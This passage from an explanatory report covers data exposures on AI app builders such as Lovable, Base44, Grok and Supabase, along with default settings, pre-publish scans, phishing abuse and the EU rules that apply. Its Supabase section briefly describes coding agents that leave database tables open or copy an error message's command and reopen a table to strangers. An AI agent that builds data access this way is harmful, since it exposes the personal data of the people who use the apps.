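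During 2025, Lovable gradually closed access to the code and conversations of public projects, and in November it made all new projects private by default. On 3 February 2026, it accidentally reopened that access while changing its permission system. Any Lovable user who had the link to a public project could then read its code and conversations. The mistake did not affect private projects.

The often-repeated figure of 48 days runs from 3 March, when a researcher reported the flaw, to 20 April, when he made it public. By Lovable's own dates, however, the company received the first report on 22 February, 57 days before the fix, and the exposure lasted 76 days.

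HackerOne, which handles such reports for Lovable, closed them without passing them on. Lovable accepts the blame because its instructions to HackerOne still described public conversations as intended behavior. Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours of the researcher publishing his finding, so almost all of the delay came from the reporting process.

The researcher also accused Lovable of patching only new projects. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* reports that he could not access a project from April 2026 but could still access an older one by the same developer. But new projects had been private by default since November, so that default, rather than a partial patch, may explain his result.

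Access to source code can lead to a worse leak if the code contains database credentials. The Next Web reports that the researcher found such credentials in a project belonging to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit. Its exposed data included real people's names and job titles, as well as customer numbers from the payment company Stripe.

Lovable's first public response was poor. The company wrote, "We did not suffer a data breach", and blamed unclear documentation, according to Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach*. Two days later, it called that response dismissive. It also made existing public projects private, except for its official templates, and promised to update HackerOne's instructions whenever it changes who can access user data. At that point, it was still working out which projects strangers had viewed.

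Wiz found a more direct failure at Base44 in 2025. Anyone could create a verified account for a private app by sending the app's identifier, which was visible in its web address, to two undocumented addresses. This let outsiders into apps that their owners had correctly restricted, including apps that required a company login. Wix fixed the flaw within a day of Wiz's report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

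### Private unless the owner shares it

The simplest way for a host to protect a customer's app is to keep it private until the owner chooses to make it public. RedAccess's researchers told Axios that some app builders instead made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

Grok's app builder, which SpaceXSI opened to all users in August 2026, still had a public default in November. When Claroc's researchers clicked "Publish", Grok offered three levels of access, with "Anyone with the link" selected by default. In ChatGPT's app builder, the default was "Only me". Claroc found 37,571 Grok apps online, and 35,578 of them (about 95%) opened without a sign-in.

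The default probably explains only part of that 95%. Most of the open apps were games, landing pages and calculators, which people usually publish for others to use, and Claroc did not count open ChatGPT apps for comparison. But about one in ten contained internal business or personal data. Claroc estimates that about 2%, or 700 apps, contained something serious. These included an intensive care briefing on a single patient and a timesheet whose code contained every employee's password.

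The "anyone with the link" option is also less safe than it sounds. xAI's launch announcement listed it separately from "the whole internet", but strangers can find the link without being sent it. When somebody opens a Grok app, their computer looks up the app's address in the domain name system, and some companies record these lookups in databases that anyone with an account can search.

According to Claroc, SpaceXSI took down 24 apps made by its own staff and staff at the social network X, but not other users' apps. Switching all the other apps to private would have broken many games and calculators that people meant to share. Asking each owner to confirm the privacy setting would probably be better.

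A private default no longer protects an app once its owner shares it. Files and apps made with Anthropic's Claude are private until the user creates a public link, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found publicly shared ones in Google's results. The clinic's booking site has to be open to the public, so its patients depend on the database rules to keep their data private.

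### Closing new database tables

Supabase changed an important database default in 2026. It had previously made every new table in the standard part of a database reachable from the web, so a table without row-level security was exposed as soon as somebody created it. Under the new default, web visitors can't reach a new table until the developer adds a line such as this:

```sql
grant select on appointments to authenticated;
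```

The grant lets logged-in users query the table, but row-level security still determines which rows they get. If an agent sets up neither, the table stays inaccessible.

Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that the old default suited a time when a person reviewed each new table. Agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody reviews. Supabase offered the new setting from 28 April 2026, began making it the default for new projects on 30 May, and scheduled it for all existing projects on 30 October. Abbi Labs confirms that the October change took effect. Existing tables keep their old access, even in projects with the new setting.

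Suppose the receptionist built the clinic's site in early April and the agent left the `appointments` table open. When Supabase's new default takes effect for the site on 30 October, that table stays open. In November she asks for a waiting list, and the agent creates a second table that is closed to strangers by default, but they can still read every appointment in the first. The new default likewise closed none of the 16,326 readable databases that UpGuard reported in September. Supabase left existing tables alone so that running apps would keep working.

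Under the new default, a program that tries to read a closed table gets an error that includes the command for opening it. Supabase says this lets agents correct themselves, but the example in its announcement opens the table to visitors who haven't logged in. An agent that copies the example without adding row-level security would recreate the original fault. Supabase could reduce this risk by refusing the command, or at least warning about it, when the table has no row-level security.

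The change is still a clear improvement, because the data is now protected by default. The code also records any decision to open a table, so Mara or a scanner can find it.

### Scanning before publication

An app builder can also look for open tables before an app goes live. In June 2026, Lovable (2026) introduced an automatic scan that takes 10 to 15 seconds and runs whenever somebody publishes. It looks for problems including rules that let everyone in and tables without row-level security.

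This quick scan doesn't check the app's own code for logic mistakes. Lovable has a deeper scan for that, which takes two to four minutes, but customers don't have to run it before publishing. The quick scan should catch the clinic's open table, but it would probably have missed the backwards login check in Khan's education app. The mistake in Claroc's sales list was also in the app's code.

If the quick scan finds a critical problem, most customers can still publish. Lovable warns them and lets them either send the problem to its agent or publish anyway. Administrators can block publication while critical findings remain, but that setting is on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a similar scan with an optional block. Sticklight, a smaller app builder, warns users about critical problems but never stops them from publishing, according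 to its *Security scanner*.

Lovable's defaults seem backwards, because large companies, which often have security staff, get the strictest one, while people like the receptionist get a warning they can dismiss. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so a receptionist who wants to open bookings on Monday will very likely click "publish anyway".

A host could let an app with a critical finding go live for invited users only. Blocking every flagged app would be too strict, since scanners make mistakes and some tables are meant to be public. The receptionist could keep testing with colleagues, and the host would open the site to everyone once she had fixed the problem or confirmed, in plain language, that strangers may read the table. She might lose some time to a false alarm, but strangers couldn't read her patients' data while she checked.

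Hosts can also make findings easier to fix. Lovable gives each user ten free fixes, each of which becomes available again after 24 hours. Its agent can also repair simple database mistakes on its own during later work, but users have to switch this on and it uses their paid credits. Making these repairs free and on by default would suit people who can't judge the findings, if the repairs rarely break anything.

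It isn't clear how many leaks Lovable's scan has prevented. Crissy Field's sample, which runs from December 2025 to September 2026, includes projects from before and after the automatic scan launched, but the totals Cornelißen reports don't separate the two groups.

### The apps already online

Defaults and scans at publication do little for an app that nobody has updated in a year. Suppose a host has 10,000 apps online, of which 500 leak personal data. Over the next year, customers build another 10,000. Without any change, 500 of those would leak too, but a safer default cuts that to 50. The host can also scan the old apps, warn the owners of those that leak, and suspend any app that still leaks after a set deadline. Assume that the scan finds all 500 and that 40% of the warned owners fix the problem in time.

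| What the host does | Old apps that leak | New apps that leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sets a safer default | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Also warns the owners of old apps | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Also suspends old apps after the deadline | 0 | 50 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A default that prevents nine out of ten new leaks doesn't fix any of the old ones, so after a year the old apps make up 500 of the 550 that leak.

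Warnings work only if the owner reads them, understands them and still cares about the app. Supabase emailed the owners and administrators of all active projects about its new default, including one notice five weeks before the October change and a final one a week before. Judging by a discussion on Supabase's site, at least one recipient was unsure what the notice meant, even though it included the necessary commands. A warning to the receptionist should say "strangers can read your patients' appointments" and offer a button that blocks public access to the table.

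Suspension doesn't require the owner to act, so it is the most effective measure for abandoned apps and also the most likely to do harm. A business could lose its booking system because the scan wrongly flagged its price list as private data. If the scan wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 harmless old apps, that adds 95 apps to those flagged correctly. If none of their owners respond either, the host would suspend 395 apps, nearly a quarter of them harmless.

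The host can limit the damage by suspending only what is dangerous. If it controls the database, it could block outside access to the leaking table and leave the rest of the site running. It should act immediately when the data is clearly sensitive, such as passport numbers or medical notes, and give owners more time when the finding is doubtful. If the database belongs to another company, as in Khan's case, taking down the app isn't enough, because strangers can still query the database directly.

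A host can sometimes change the settings on existing projects safely. When Lovable made its existing public projects private in April 2026, published sites kept working because the setting controlled only who could open a project in the editor.

### Phishing sites on the host's address

Some customers build apps to harm visitors. A phishing site, for example, imitates a trusted company to collect people's passwords or card numbers. An AI app builder lets these customers make a convincing copy quickly and gives it an address on the builder's domain, which email filters may be less likely to block because so many legitimate sites share it.

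RedAccess found phishing sites, made with Lovable, that imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Index.vn's *Vibe coding crisis about 5000 AI generated apps expose data online*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, adds Costco to the list. Lovable told Axios that it had started reviewing and removing the sites.

The best indication of scale comes from the email security company Proofpoint, which reported in August 2025 that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses in email each month since February. The figure counts web addresses rather than separate sites and doesn't show how many people gave away a password. Plushcap's *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* summarises Lovable's own account of a screening programme that blocked about 1,000 violations of the company's rules. That number includes malware and other banned content as well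 as phishing, so it can't be compared with Proofpoint's.

Deadlines make no sense for phishing, because the owner already knows what the site does and can collect passwords until the host removes it. A fake bank login page is also easier to judge than a readable table. Hosts should therefore suspend phishing sites before hearing appeals. At first, they should suspend only the offending site, not the customer's whole account. A filter can mistake a joke page for fraud, and suspending the account could close unrelated apps that businesses use every day.

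### What EU law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the "controller" of its patients' data because it decides what to collect and why. An app builder that stores the data on the clinic's behalf is usually a "processor". A processor must keep the data secure and tell the clinic without undue delay if it learns of a breach. The clinic must still meet its own duties even if an AI wrote the database rules.

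If strangers could read the appointments, the clinic may have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, as Cornelißen notes. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but that would be hard to argue for health records. If the risk to patients is high, the clinic must tell them too.

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, as Digital Journal summarises it, personal data also should not be open by default to an indefinite number of people. A public default on an app builder seems to conflict with this, but the article binds data controllers, so the legal problem is mainly the clinic's. The regulation only encourages software makers to design for data protection.

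The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead. It covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU, along with the remote services those products need to work. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or learns of a severe security incident, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties, including secure default settings, start on 11 December 2027.

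An ordinary website generally falls outside the Act, and so does an online service that isn't part of a covered product. The clinic's booking site is probably outside it too. If Mara sold clinics a phone app for bookings, the app and the server behind it would probably be covered, and she would be the manufacturer. Even then, a researcher's report of an open table wouldn't trigger the 24-hour duty without evidence of exploitation or a severe incident.

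A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover a loss of privacy alone, so most of the clinic's patients couldn't use it to claim for leaked appointments. If a patient did suffer a covered harm, a court might have to decide whether the app builder made the faulty app or only the tool that generated it.

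Patients would usually have a better claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. They could bring it against the clinic, or against the host if the host had broken its own duties as a processor.
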